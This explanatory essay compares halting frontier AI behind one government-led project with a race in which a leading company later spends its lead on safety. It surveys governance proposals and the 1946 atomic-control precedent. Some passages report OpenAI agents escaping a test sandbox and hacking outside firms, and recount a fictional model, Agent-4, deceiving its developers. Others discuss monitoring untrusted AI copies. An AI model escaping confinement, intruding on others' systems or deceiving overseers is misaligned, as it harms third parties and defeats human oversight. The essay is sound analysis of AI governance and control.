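# Halting frontier AI for one government-led safety project, or letting a few secretive leaders race

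## The two strategies and the terms of the comparison

Very capable AI may be dangerous, and the research that could make it safe takes time. People who agree on this still disagree about how to get that time. One strategy is a halt, in which governments stop nearly all training of more capable models while a single government-led project continues slowly, far ahead of anyone who cheats. The other is to let a few fast, secretive companies keep competing. Its supporters hope that a responsible company will stay in front until the models become dangerous, then stop improving them and use its remaining lead for safety research. This is called "burning the lead", where the lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability.

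Both strategies depend on conditions that are hard to meet. A halt works only if nearly every serious developer stops, in China as well as in the United States, and if inspectors can catch those who carry on in secret. For the race to work, a company must be willing to stop while it is winning, and its lead must be large enough by then for stopping to be worth much. Some people dislike both strategies and would prefer either a halt with no project exempted or many developers continuing in the open.

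### Technical background

Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time, together with the research that extends them. To train such a model, a developer runs it over huge amounts of text and practice problems and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the results improve. Training takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and the largest training runs take more than 10²⁵ of them. Few companies design the chips, few factories make them, and the biggest data centres use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Computing power is therefore the easiest part of AI development for a government to find and count, and most plans for a halt begin with it.

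Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same computation yield a more capable model. It complicates both strategies, because a legal limit on FLOP that blocks dangerous models this year will block fewer of them next year, and a rival who copies the leader's methods can catch up without buying more chips.

Alignment means getting an AI system's aims and behaviour to match what its developers or society intend. Developers can do this tolerably well for present systems, but that does not mean they could do it for superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and put the chance that AI kills all humans within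 a decade above 10%.

In automated AI research, AI systems write the code, run the experiments and propose the improvements that go into better AI systems. If they come to do most of this work, each generation could help produce the next one sooner, and the very rapid progress that would result is called an intelligence explosion. A lead of a few months, which is a modest commercial advantage in most industries, could then be the difference between having a useful assistant and having a superintelligence. The leader would therefore have the most to gain from continuing just when it had planned to stop.

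### Who continues, who controls, what stays secret, and when to go slowly

The two strategies differ in who may continue frontier work, who controls those who continue, what they keep secret, and whether the slow phase comes at the beginning or the end.

Writers on the subject often label the possible plans with letters, but there are two sets of letters. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorts plans by how much political will they need. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation, and in Plan B the US government secures extra time for safety work. In Plan C, a leading company uses up its own lead and then quickly hands the research over to AI systems, in a possibly "janky" way. In Plan D, hardly anyone in charge cares, and a small team inside a company does what it can with a little computing power.

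Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040* (2026) with five others. This scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, uses the same letters for different plans. Its Plan A is a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and allows dozens of companies to catch up with the frontier. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* summarizes the other plans as sabotage China (B), use some of the lead for safety (C), race at full speed (D) and halt indefinitely (S).

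The word "halt" describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A poorly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), existing companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would continue to train and sell models, but in data centres that the United States and China both monitor, and under a capability ceiling that the two countries raise at the same rate. Rodriguez and Cox, in their own summary of the plan, stress that it creates no global regulator, and that each country instead regulates its own companies while everyone can verify what the others are doing.

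The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, favours a stricter arrangement. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its governance team proposed that countries first build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop frontier work on demand, and later use it. The stop would last until researchers had good reason to think progress could resume without catastrophe, which might take decades.

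| Option | Who may continue | Who controls them | What stays secret | When the slow phase comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt with a single project | One government-led or multinational project | The government or governments behind it | Methods and models | From the start, for years |
| Leading-lab race, then burning the lead, as in Greenblatt's Plan C | A few competing companies | Their executives | Methods, and often the best models | At the end, while the lead lasts |
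| National project that races | One project in the country concerned, plus its foreign rivals | The national government | Methods and models | Late, if at all |
| Halt in which nobody continues, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan S | Nobody | Governments police the ban | Little, since inspectors must see what chips are doing | At once, with no fixed end |
| Many continue in the open, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A | Dozens of companies | Each country's own regulator, with foreign verification | Users' activity | From the start, under a rising ceiling |

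The single project and the leading-lab race are similarly secretive, though people sometimes present them as opposites. They differ in who holds the secrets and in timing. The AI Futures Project's Plan A starts with a slow phase, like the single project, but spreads the work among many companies and publishes the methods.

### A national project that races

A government can take over frontier work without slowing it down. A racing national project and a single project protected by a halt would look alike from the outside, since each would be one organisation with heavy security and officials in charge. But the racing project would still have competitors abroad, so it would lose some of its lead with every month of caution. Under a halt, those competitors would have stopped, leaving only covert projects as a threat.

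MIRI's team treated the racing version as a separate scenario, the US National Project, in which the American government tries to build advanced AI first and gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. They rated its risks of war, authoritarian lock-in and loss of control to AI as high, and its risk of misuse by outsiders as low, because a central project can keep the technology away from terrorists. They rated the risks of their preferred halt as low, except for lock-in, which they rated as medium. The team already favoured a halt, and the halt they rated has no frontier project running inside it. Their ratings therefore don't apply to the single project, which could still lose control of its own system or misuse it.

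Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers what would happen if a single project replaced the Western companies now trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work. The companies would no longer race each other, though teams within the project might, and regulation could ease competition between the companies without a merger. The paper's summary table leaves the effect on China open. The United States might speed up because it could pool its computing power, or it might slow down, and China might speed up in response.

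A project can also adopt its own safeguards for stopping work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends risk thresholds beyond which work must stop, emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders can trigger, and freedom to abandon rapid development if the evidence turns against it. These measures would be useful in either kind of project, but the officials in charge of a racing one would have to stop work while believing that a foreign rival was about to pass them.

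### From the pause letter to the state project

The idea of halting frontier AI reached a wide public on 22 March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

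This was a modest request by the standards of 2026. The letter asked all frontier developers to pause together while labs and outside experts wrote shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would then check. It did not propose a single project, and the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it sought no ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market. The signatories did object to leaving decisions about AI development to "unelected tech leaders". The leading developers did not pause, and by September 2023 the institute was calling for regulation instead, in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

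Others were already considering a role for the state in building AI. In May 2023 the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposed that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose their plans in confidence to a government project and develop safety protocols together. The government would also own highly secure data centres, physically cut off from outside networks. The plan was partly meant to prevent an arms race.

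A year later, the analogy was still in use, but for a different purpose. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that "no startup can handle superintelligence". In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he forecast that the race itself would bring about some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme for AGI. A commentary in Lawfare argued that the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model and the Apollo programme a better one, but its author also wanted the United States to win a competition. By the end of 2024, "a Manhattan Project for AI" could therefore mean either a way to calm the race or a way to win it, and the phrase is still ambiguous.

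### The frontier in December 2026

The leading AI companies are American, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks they are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

The leaders keep their best models private. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some employees want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, but there is plenty of public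 evidence for the gap. For example, an unreleased research version of Anthropic's model, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been an open problem for more than 150 years.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). A model kept inside a company can still affect outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

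AI also does a good deal of AI research now, though exactly how much is hard to establish. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code, but a company can automate most of its coding and still depend on people for ideas. A better measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's records and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with some 80% of the speed-up, as Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Their estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and came to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration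 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI automating the research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic already has. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study and saw only the public version. Her view fits METR's central estimate but would be wrong if the true factor were 1.4, so it seems likely but unproven. METR's researchers found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

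No law or treaty requires any developer to stop. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", for an international framework that could slow development. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, responded to the general idea in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asks for legislation to slow the pace and is delaying one of his own company's training runs. The AI Futures Project disagrees with him. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. He would have the work resume only if China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as the United States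 could manage without losing.

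## The case for a general halt with one government-led project

The main argument for combining a halt with a single project is that the project could then be cautious without losing its lead. Its managers could spend a year on one worrying test result and still be ahead when they resumed. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a project run by the United States and its allies, and puts a high value on even a few months of such pauses during an intelligence explosion.

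The companies' safety policies don't give them this freedom. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) objected that these policies let each company decide when a competitor is reckless enough to excuse breaking the policy. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out that Anthropic's policy did allow the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could have one list of results that would stop work, and nobody would gain by keeping a shorter one.

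Supporters also want to bring safety researchers together. Hogarth (2023), in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, found fewer than 100 alignment researchers at the core AGI companies in 2021, about 2% of the staff at DeepMind and 7% at OpenAI. Hogarth, an investor in more than 50 AI start-ups, regretted that the field's most gifted people were "competing rather than collaborating". But it isn't obvious that researchers would do better in a single project. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, want a single project but concede that a variety of research groups would probably speed up safety research. As a compromise, they propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction, but this network would be harder to secure than one lab.

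Security is the stronger argument. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Level three would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but no AI company had reached it in 2024. Keeping out a determined state takes level four or five, which means vetting people's finances and private lives, banning personal devices and putting researchers in windowless rooms. Companies are unlikely to do this voluntarily, because they would lose staff and slow their research, but a government could impose it on one site. Someone would also have to guard the old models still held by the companies that had stopped.

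### From the trigger to the release

Hogarth expected that only a catastrophe caused by misuse would alert governments to the danger. Astral Codex Ten imagines a less violent trigger for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a series of "Mythos moments", named after Anthropic's model, that convince the US government it has lost control. Forethought thinks much depends on what American leaders expect from AI. If they expect something like electricity, they might join an international project largely to share the cost. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they would accept much larger sacrifices. Forethought considers the first belief more likely, which makes a halt harder to achieve because it would require the larger sacrifices.

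Under the MAGIC plan, governments would enforce the halt by ordering cloud-computing providers to block any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP outside the consortium. Providers already track the size of the jobs they run, so the blocking could start quickly. Later, member states would register advanced chips and deny them, along with the machines that make them, to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Miotti adds a second, lower threshold. Companies could train models between the two thresholds if they first showed a regulator that the work was safe, and could train freely below the lower one.

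How much a halt would restrict companies depends heavily on the level of the cap. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The MAGIC limit would forbid anyone outside the project from training a model with even a tenth of that compute, which would take training back to roughly the level of the original ChatGPT. Forethought's draft treaty sets its limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, fifty times GPT-4's compute, which would leave companies a lot of room. Both proposals allow the threshold to change to keep up with algorithmic progress.

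The project then needs people, chips and models. Hogarth wanted the companies to merge, and reminded OpenAI that its charter speaks of a willingness to "merge and assist". Belfield describes a slower route in five phases:

1. The United States and its allies agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of chips in advance, since companies will already have bought the current one.
2. The pilot trains a frontier model, with risk assessments before, during and after.
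3. If that goes well, the members pay for a larger cluster.
4. They fold in the remaining private and national projects, if necessary by selling advanced chips only to the partnership.
5. They seek agreements with adversaries.

In this sequence the halt is the fourth step, and it comes after the companies have kept developing frontier AI for years. Halting at the start would avoid that, but thousands of researchers and many chips might then sit idle while officials set up the project. Transferring models raises another problem, because a company can give the government a copy and keep the original. The transfer therefore protects nobody unless inspectors can also confirm that the company has deleted or locked up the original.

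Forethought has the most detailed plan for governance, which it bases on Intelsat, the American-led satellite consortium founded in 1964. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, but major ones, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding countries. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone and block major ones. Training the next, more capable model is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could apparently order it alone, as long as it followed a safety policy for development that the members had agreed on by a two-thirds vote.

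Under the MAGIC plan, the project would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. It would slowly build more capable ones only after that succeeded. If the proof failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Safety Features* recommends a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. The technical team would present one before training, after the main phase of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to further systems or data. A supermajority of the project's board would have to approve each time.

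Nuclear engineers already work this way. American reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, which they can calculate because they understand reactors. *Safety Features* acknowledges that nobody can yet write a watertight safety case for an AI system much more capable than today's, and by the proposal's own account, long pauses would probably follow. "Provably safe" is an even stricter standard. If no one ever meets it, frontier development stops entirely, even though the single project has a large budget.

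Hogarth would let systems be released from the facility for sale once they were provably safe. Hausenloy and colleagues would begin with narrow scientific results, such as medical discoveries, which the consortium could check and then give to all members at almost no cost. General-purpose systems would come later, with some arrangement for dividing the profits. Forethought wants the project to build superintelligence eventually and treats the treaty it proposes as temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

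### Who is inside, who stops and who holds the results

The designs differ most over China. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The merged lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, and the countries would split the computing power for running them about equally. Neither country would then have reason to fear that the other was about to dominate it.

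Belfield thinks a project with China is neither feasible nor desirable. He considers CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many people take as a model for AI, a poor comparison because its research has little military use. His own model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads and allies get access roughly in proportion to what they pay. He notes that the programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

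| Design | Who is inside | Who must stop | Who holds the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth's "Island" | Experts in one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks | Everyone else trying to build "God-like AI" | The facility, until a system is provably safe |
| MAGIC | Scientists from the member states, ideally including the United States and China | Everyone else, above 10²⁴ FLOP | The consortium, which shares checked results with all members |
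| Joint US-China laboratory | A merged American and Chinese company with money from both governments | Nobody | Both countries, each with its own version |
| Belfield's allied partnership | The United States, allied democracies and their companies | Nobody at first, then the members' other projects | The members, with the United States first in line |
| Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" | The United States, eight founding allies, later members and the companies they hire | Members, and any outsiders who want AI trade, above 10²⁷ FLOP | The organisation, with encrypted parts of each model spread among the founders |
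| Purely national project | The US government and its contractors | American competitors | The US government |

Only the Island and MAGIC fully match the argument for a halt. The joint laboratory would end the race between the two governments, but other companies could continue, and the plan works only while the laboratory remains the best in the world. Its managers couldn't stop for a year over a bad test result, because a competitor would overtake the laboratory and both governments would lose their reason to stay. Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament outright because they think the civilian benefits of AI are too large to give up.

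The allied designs rely on a long lead because China may not stop. Forethought would get that lead by funding training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This would bring AGI forward, which Forethought would gladly accept in exchange for more control over when to stop and start. The trade-off makes sense only if the project does slow down later. A country outside the project would see an enormous American-led training programme and a promise of future caution.

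Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project came first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. The national project was the most secure but came last for peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse. These rankings are his own judgements, and he stresses that the field has no consensus. Still, the designs that would be safest if they worked tend to need the most countries to agree, while the national project needs only one.

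### Safeguards inside the project

A government that centralises the work still needs to learn of dangers in time to act. *Safety Features* deals with a purely American project and takes no position on whether there should be one. It proposes that technical teams report on their models at regular intervals, after each set increase in training, and whenever a model shows an ability on a prearranged list. The reporting thresholds would be well below the level that requires a pause, so that leaders have some warning. For emergencies, it borrows from CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence to the White House since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

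A junior engineer who feared that a training run posed an immediate danger would tell one designated colleague, who would halt the run at once, much as Toyota's factory workers can stop the production line. While on duty, that colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had become good at persuading people. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, the board and a senior official would hear of it within a few more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. A halt of more than about an hour would need a senior signature, to guard against sabotage by someone who merely wants to slow the project.

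Congress would give the board, mostly civilian technical experts, legal power to refuse a new training run. Staff who disagreed with a decision could appeal, anonymously if they wished, to a panel that would have to resolve the dispute. The proposal also calls for a firm limit on how much AI systems may speed up the research. If they made it thirty times faster, people might need thirty times as many hours to check it.

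The United States also needs to prepare for the possibility of abandoning the goal of building AGI. A team with no part in running the project would estimate the risk at each stage. A separate intelligence unit would track Chinese progress, so that the people building AGI couldn't exaggerate it to justify going faster. A national laboratory, perhaps with foreign partners, would develop ways to verify an international agreement. If the board paused the work because of a serious danger, the United States would tell China, ideally show it the evidence, and propose a treaty. Without these preparations, leaders who learned that AGI was too dangerous to build might see no better option than to build it before China did.

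### The plans for atomic energy in 1946

Governments considered a very similar project once before. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, published a plan for the international control of atomic energy. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, had written most of it. The board proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. Countries could do less dangerous work, such as medical research, under licence.

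The consultants didn't believe that inspectors could reliably police national plants, because the same plant could serve peaceful or military ends. If the Authority alone could operate such plants, any other plant would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to judge anyone's intentions. The single AI project has the same advantage over a system of licences. The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a monopoly by seizing those on its soil. Forethought's plan to put half the project's data centres outside the United States follows similar reasoning.

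President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, after the system of control was working. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then discuss controls. He also refused to give up the veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

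The Baruch Plan failed partly because it required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had the only bombs and the knowledge to make more. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, and his spies had penetrated the American one, so he had a realistic alternative to signing. Historians disagree about whether he would have accepted any version of the plan. Baruch's terms on the veto made it easier to refuse, but removing them would not have changed which country had to act first.

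China would face the same question if a halt exempted an American project, because Beijing would have to stop while Washington continued, whether Washington held 52% of the votes or all of them. MAGIC handles this better because China could belong to the project from the start, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest building it somewhere neutral, such as Singapore. They prefer to cite the Montreal Protocol, which succeeded in phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The atomic comparison is closer, because industry had substitutes for those chemicals and militaries were not competing for them.

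AI may be easier to control than uranium was in one respect. Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods that governments control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But Chinese developers are much closer behind American ones than the Soviet Union was behind the United States in 1946, and inspectors can't tell permitted from forbidden computing by looking at a machine.

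### Whether governments would merge the companies at all

Some analysts expect that governments will never build a single project, because they can get what they want without one. On this view, known as soft nationalization, the US government will gradually add controls over AI companies as its worries about national security grow, and will take full ownership only as a last resort. Before that, it could audit the companies, vet their staff and customers, restrict what they publish, set security rules, ration chips, put officials into management or buy shares.

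The argument depends on the difference between controlling a company and owning it. American officials care most about issues like cyberweapons and Chinese access to technology, which they can control while leaving the companies to sell everything else. Taking the companies over would be far harder. The AI laboratories are part of some of the world's largest corporations, whose plans and share prices depend on them, and the owners would fight expropriation in court. Belfield agrees that nationalisation is unlikely. He adds that buying the companies at market rates would cost trillions of dollars, and that for decades the US government has had little experience running such projects. He therefore proposes a partnership from which the companies can profit.

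These are good reasons to doubt that a government would centralise AI as an ordinary industrial policy. They have less force if its leaders believe that a rival is about to build superintelligence, or that their own companies might kill everyone. Governments facing a major war have overcome worse legal and financial obstacles. A government might also not need to buy anything. According to *Safety Features*, the Defense Production Act may let a president require companies to accept defence contracts and direct scarce materials to the government's project. If the project took all the necessary computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether a president could go that far without Congress or the courts.

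The government could thus bring about a halt by using enough of these levers. The people who predict soft nationalization don't expect it to, because they think the government won't slow AI down without an agreement that includes China. They expect several supervised companies to keep competing, perhaps with better security. None of these companies could stop without falling behind, so the government would take on much of the responsibility without gaining time, which is the main benefit of a single project.

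### How a safety project could turn into a race

If a government builds the project, its officials will be the first to learn of every new ability, including military ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews fears that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work. Some experts think countermeasures would defeat such systems, but a government that believed in them might still hurry to get them first. The paper also quotes President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" An administration that thinks this way might gladly approve a single project but have no interest in the halt.

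The Manhattan Project shows how the purpose of a government-led project can change. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but the work continued after Germany surrendered. A panel of four physicists advised the government on using the bomb against Japan, but the government did not have to follow their advice. Other scientists on the project protested without success. Several participants later thought that false estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven much of the haste.

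Supporters of a single AI project can correctly reply that officials will discover AI's military value whether they own the laboratory or read about it in a company's announcement, but this doesn't show that officials would be as cautious if they owned the laboratory as if they didn't. A better reply is that the halt removes the main excuse for hurrying. If rivals have verifiably stopped, a general who wants the next model sooner can't argue that an enemy is about to have it. He could still argue for using the lead, but that concern is more about how the government uses its power than about how fast it develops AI.

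The safeguards would help somewhat. A board with authority from Congress could refuse a training run, while the physicists of 1945 had no comparable power. But *Safety Features* would keep the board out of strategic decisions, and it acknowledges that worries about competitors could still affect how much risk the board accepts. Belfield puts more trust in allies, who would have to know when a large training run was planned, would want a say, and could withdraw their money and expertise if the project turned aggressive.

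Forethought would go further and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres, partly in case the United States builds AGI with its allies and then seizes the machines. The switches could also prevent a hasty training run, but half of the machines would be in the United States, where a determined government could send in engineers to disconnect the switches before anyone used them.

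## The case for staying ahead and slowing down at the end

Governments may never agree to a general halt. Without one, a careful company that stops on its own leaves its competitors to build the same technology, perhaps with less care. Supporters of the leading-lab race conclude that the most careful developer should stay ahead, tell the others as little as possible, and slow down only when doing so will achieve the most.

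Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that safety is expensive because a company has to pay for monitoring during training and delay its work when something looks risky. Only a company with a lead and some market power can afford that. If the leading companies paused now, he expects the trailing ones would catch up and companies would then take bigger risks. Decker, whose post carried an advertisement for the AI company Mechanize, also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. The case for waiting to slow down depends heavily on such forecasts. If AI could escape control sooner than he thinks, the leader might slow down too late.

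In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that the slow phase should come last. A company that stops just before superintelligence can use very advanced AI systems to do its alignment research. It can also study the systems it is worried about, whereas a company that stops years earlier has to guess from weaker models how the later ones will behave.

A hypothetical company with a six-month lead gets six months of safety research if it stops today. If it waits until AI makes that research ten times faster, it could do the equivalent of five years of research in the same six months. But its competitors will be using AI too. If they are then moving three times as fast, they will close the gap in two months, and the leader will get the equivalent of 20 months' work. That is still more than it would get by stopping today, but only because AI has sped up safety research more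 than it has sped up the competitors. In reality, AI might not speed up safety research more, because engineers can quickly measure whether a model has become more capable, but nobody has an equally good test of whether it is trustworthy.

### Burning the lead, step by step

The leader first widens its lead by buying chips, hiring researchers and using its best models to help build the next ones. The lead that matters may be one that several companies share. In Alexander's version, the companies that take alignment seriously agree to stop together, so they can use their joint lead over the nearest company that would carry on. Two careful companies could be level with each other and still have two months to use if that company were two months behind them.

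Meanwhile the leader has to protect what it knows. If someone steals a model's weights, the leader immediately loses its lead over them. Methods are harder to guard because employees remember them when they change jobs. Competitors can also train their own models on a released model's answers, a technique known as distillation, so the leader has a reason to keep its best models private. But it has to release some models because it needs customers to pay for the chips.

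The company must then recognise the threshold, and proposals differ on where it is. Alexander would stop just short of superintelligence. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan C, the stop comes when AI is about to take over AI research entirely. A third option is to stop at the most capable system the company believes it can control. If full automation sets off an intelligence explosion, a company that passes Plan C's stopping point might have only weeks before it reaches Alexander's. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied widely, which suggests that a company might also not know how close it is to the threshold.

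Once the leader decides to stop, it ends the training runs and experiments that would make its models more capable, and moves the researchers and chips to safety work. The boundary between safety and capabilities work is blurry, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both safety and the product. A company under pressure could describe a lot of ordinary development as alignment research.

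The leader now has thousands of copies of a near-threshold model working on alignment. They might look for cases in which the model lies, design tests that it can't recognise as tests, or work out what its internal activity means. But the aims of these copies are themselves in doubt. The company would have to isolate them, have older and more trusted models monitor their work, and prefer tasks whose results people can check. Finding an example of deception is such a task, because anyone can recognise the example once it is found. A theory of why the next model will be safe is much harder to check, and the company needs one before it can continue.

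Finally, it builds and releases an aligned superintelligence just before its competitors build their own. A competitor could still finish a dangerous system a month later, so the released system would have to make the world able to withstand the dangerous one, help persuade governments to prevent it, or prevent it by force. Supporters tend to describe this step more briefly than the others, though the plan's value depends on it.

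### Two slowdowns in fiction

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings, one of which is a slowdown of this kind. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals. By the autumn of 2027, its AI systems do most of its research, and its staff find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them. A whistleblower tells the press. A committee of executives and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese developer only a couple of months behind.

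In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, brings in outside alignment researchers, catches the system lying and shuts it down. The company goes back to an older model and uses it to build new ones that reason in plain English, so people can read what they are planning. It continues to superintelligence only after that. The president also makes the trailing American companies hand over most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. China keeps going with a system that its developers don't control either, and the two countries' AI systems eventually negotiate a settlement.

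A lot has to go right in this story. The evidence of deception has to arrive in time and in a form people can understand, the committee has to act on it without proof, and alignment has to take months of work rather than decades. Even then, OpenBrain's lead is too short, and the government has to lengthen it with other companies' chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people, and they aimed for accuracy rather than a recommendation. But they wrote the hopeful ending second, to depict a better outcome from roughly the same premises, so it is poor evidence that the plan is likely to work, even though it is good evidence that the plan is coherent.

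The AI Futures Project returned to the idea in *AI 2040*. In its Plan C, the US government sees by 2030 that AI research is about to become fully automated. It presses for a pause of a few months during the intelligence explosion to work on alignment and on controlling AI systems that may not be aligned. The US has no verified deal with China and does not try to sabotage Chinese projects, so the length of the pause depends on the American lead. Politicians push for the pause and the companies resist it, whereas in Alexander's version the companies already want to stop.

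The AI Futures Project doesn't recommend this plan. It expects that whoever wins the race will have only a small lead and won't slow down unilaterally. It also guesses that the heads of the leading companies understand the danger but carry on because each thinks he is a lesser evil than his rivals. The forecasters agree that choosing the lesser evil is usually right, but they refuse to campaign for a strategy they think has such a high chance of ending in extinction or dictatorship.

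### Alexander's fallback

Alexander, who also helped write *AI 2027*, uses the plan letters more loosely. His Plan A covers any global pause, ideally lasting decades, so it includes the AI Futures Project's Plans A and S. His Plan C covers nearly everything people might do if the race continues, even if the state runs it. He wants a global pause and thinks it offers the best chance of survival, but his argument is about what people should do in case they don't get one.

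A global pause needs public concern, informed politicians and technology for verification, while Plan C needs companies that take alignment seriously, are as far ahead as possible, have strong alignment teams and will stop when the time comes. Alexander recalls that until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought a global pause unlikely and prepared for Plan C. After ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, they rightly put more effort into a pause. He now thinks they have gone too far, and that many would ruin Plan C as a fallback for little or no improvement in the odds of a pause.

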